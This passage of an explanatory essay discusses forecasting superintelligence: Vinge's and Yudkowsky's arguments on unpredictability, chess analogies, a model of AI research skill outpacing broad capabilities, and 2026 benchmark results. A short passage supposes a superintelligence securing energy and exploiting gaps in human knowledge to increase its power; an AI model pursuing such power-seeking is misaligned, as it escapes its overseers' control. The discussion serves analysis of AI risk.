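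Yudkowsky expected such delays to be short. In 2013, he wrote that if pure thought could solve the problem of predicting protein shapes, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This shows that solving one difficult intellectual problem can leave a great deal of practical work to do, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind an AI with much broader abilities than AlphaFold.

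### Vinge's wall and the stronger chess player

These limits rule out some things a superintelligence might do, but Vinge doubted that people could foresee what it would do. When he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write down the best ideas of a much cleverer character. In 1993, Vinge applied this to history, describing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

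Yudkowsky accepts part of this. If you could predict every move of a chess program, you could play as well as it by making the same moves. The programmers of a superhuman chess program therefore can't foresee its moves without a computer's help. But Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that as we become more confident of the program's strength, we can be surer that it will win, even though we become less sure of its next move.

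LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will choose each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. For any single move, you have the same expectations of both players. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, while RandomBlue will eventually make a terrible mistake. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something you missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably bad.

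A system can also be unpredictable in one setting and predictable in another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over, because the program can only choose moves. A system that can write software, spend money and hire people has many more options, so it is much harder to list what it won't do.

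We can still forecast some things about a far more intelligent system. If we know what it is trying to achieve and have good evidence that it is better at the task than its opponents, we can expect it to succeed. We can rule out some feats, such as predicting a pinball's path for a hundred bounces. We can sometimes forecast averages, such as the typical weather in July, even when individual events are unpredictable. We can also expect the system to do things that help with almost any goal, such as securing energy. It is much harder to predict its particular inventions and methods, or when they would appear.

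Even the first kind is harder outside chess. In chess, the rules fix the goal, and we know each program's strength from thousands of games. For a new AI system, both the goal and the strength may be uncertain.

Judgments about what is impossible also depend on current knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would search for gaps in that knowledge, use the helpful ones and ignore the rest, so unknown facts are more likely to increase its power than to reduce it. He admits that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to evidence. It is a good reason to be cautious about upper limits, but it doesn't support any particular prediction about what lies beyond them.

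### When research skill runs ahead

The abilities that drive an intelligence explosion may not be the ones that matter most elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. A company's AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient while improving only slowly at running a hospital.

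In their model, this happens if each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less and less to broad capabilities. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency increases the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%, so that algorithmic progress accelerates by itself. But the same 1% rise makes further efficiency gains add 0.5% less to broad capabilities. After efficiency has risen a thousandfold, algorithmic progress is four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing at an eighth of their original rate. A company in this position would be in the middle of a software-driven explosion, but people outside it might see progress slowing.

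Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow abilities to advance fastest where a computer can quickly check the results, as in software, games and mathematics. In September 2026, they suggested that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles but make slow progress in messier fields. That month, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) reported that leading models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. The test was built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a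 set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

The contrast is smaller than it first appears. On the original questions behind *Humanity's First Exam*, people working alone without tools were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* also kept only questions that at least three out of four people answered correctly, which raised the human score. It did not report how consistent people would be across repeated tries and variants, so we can't tell whether they would do better than 86%.

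The results show that mathematical ability can rise enormously without perception becoming equally dependable. Very few mathematicians misread simple diagrams, but an AI system can be excellent at mathematics and still do so. In practice, a robot that misjudges one scene in fifty may be useless in a factory, however good it is at mathematics.

Such a gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification. Even narrow progress in mathematics and programming would affect the economy. They also point out that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly improve the abilities that lagged behind.
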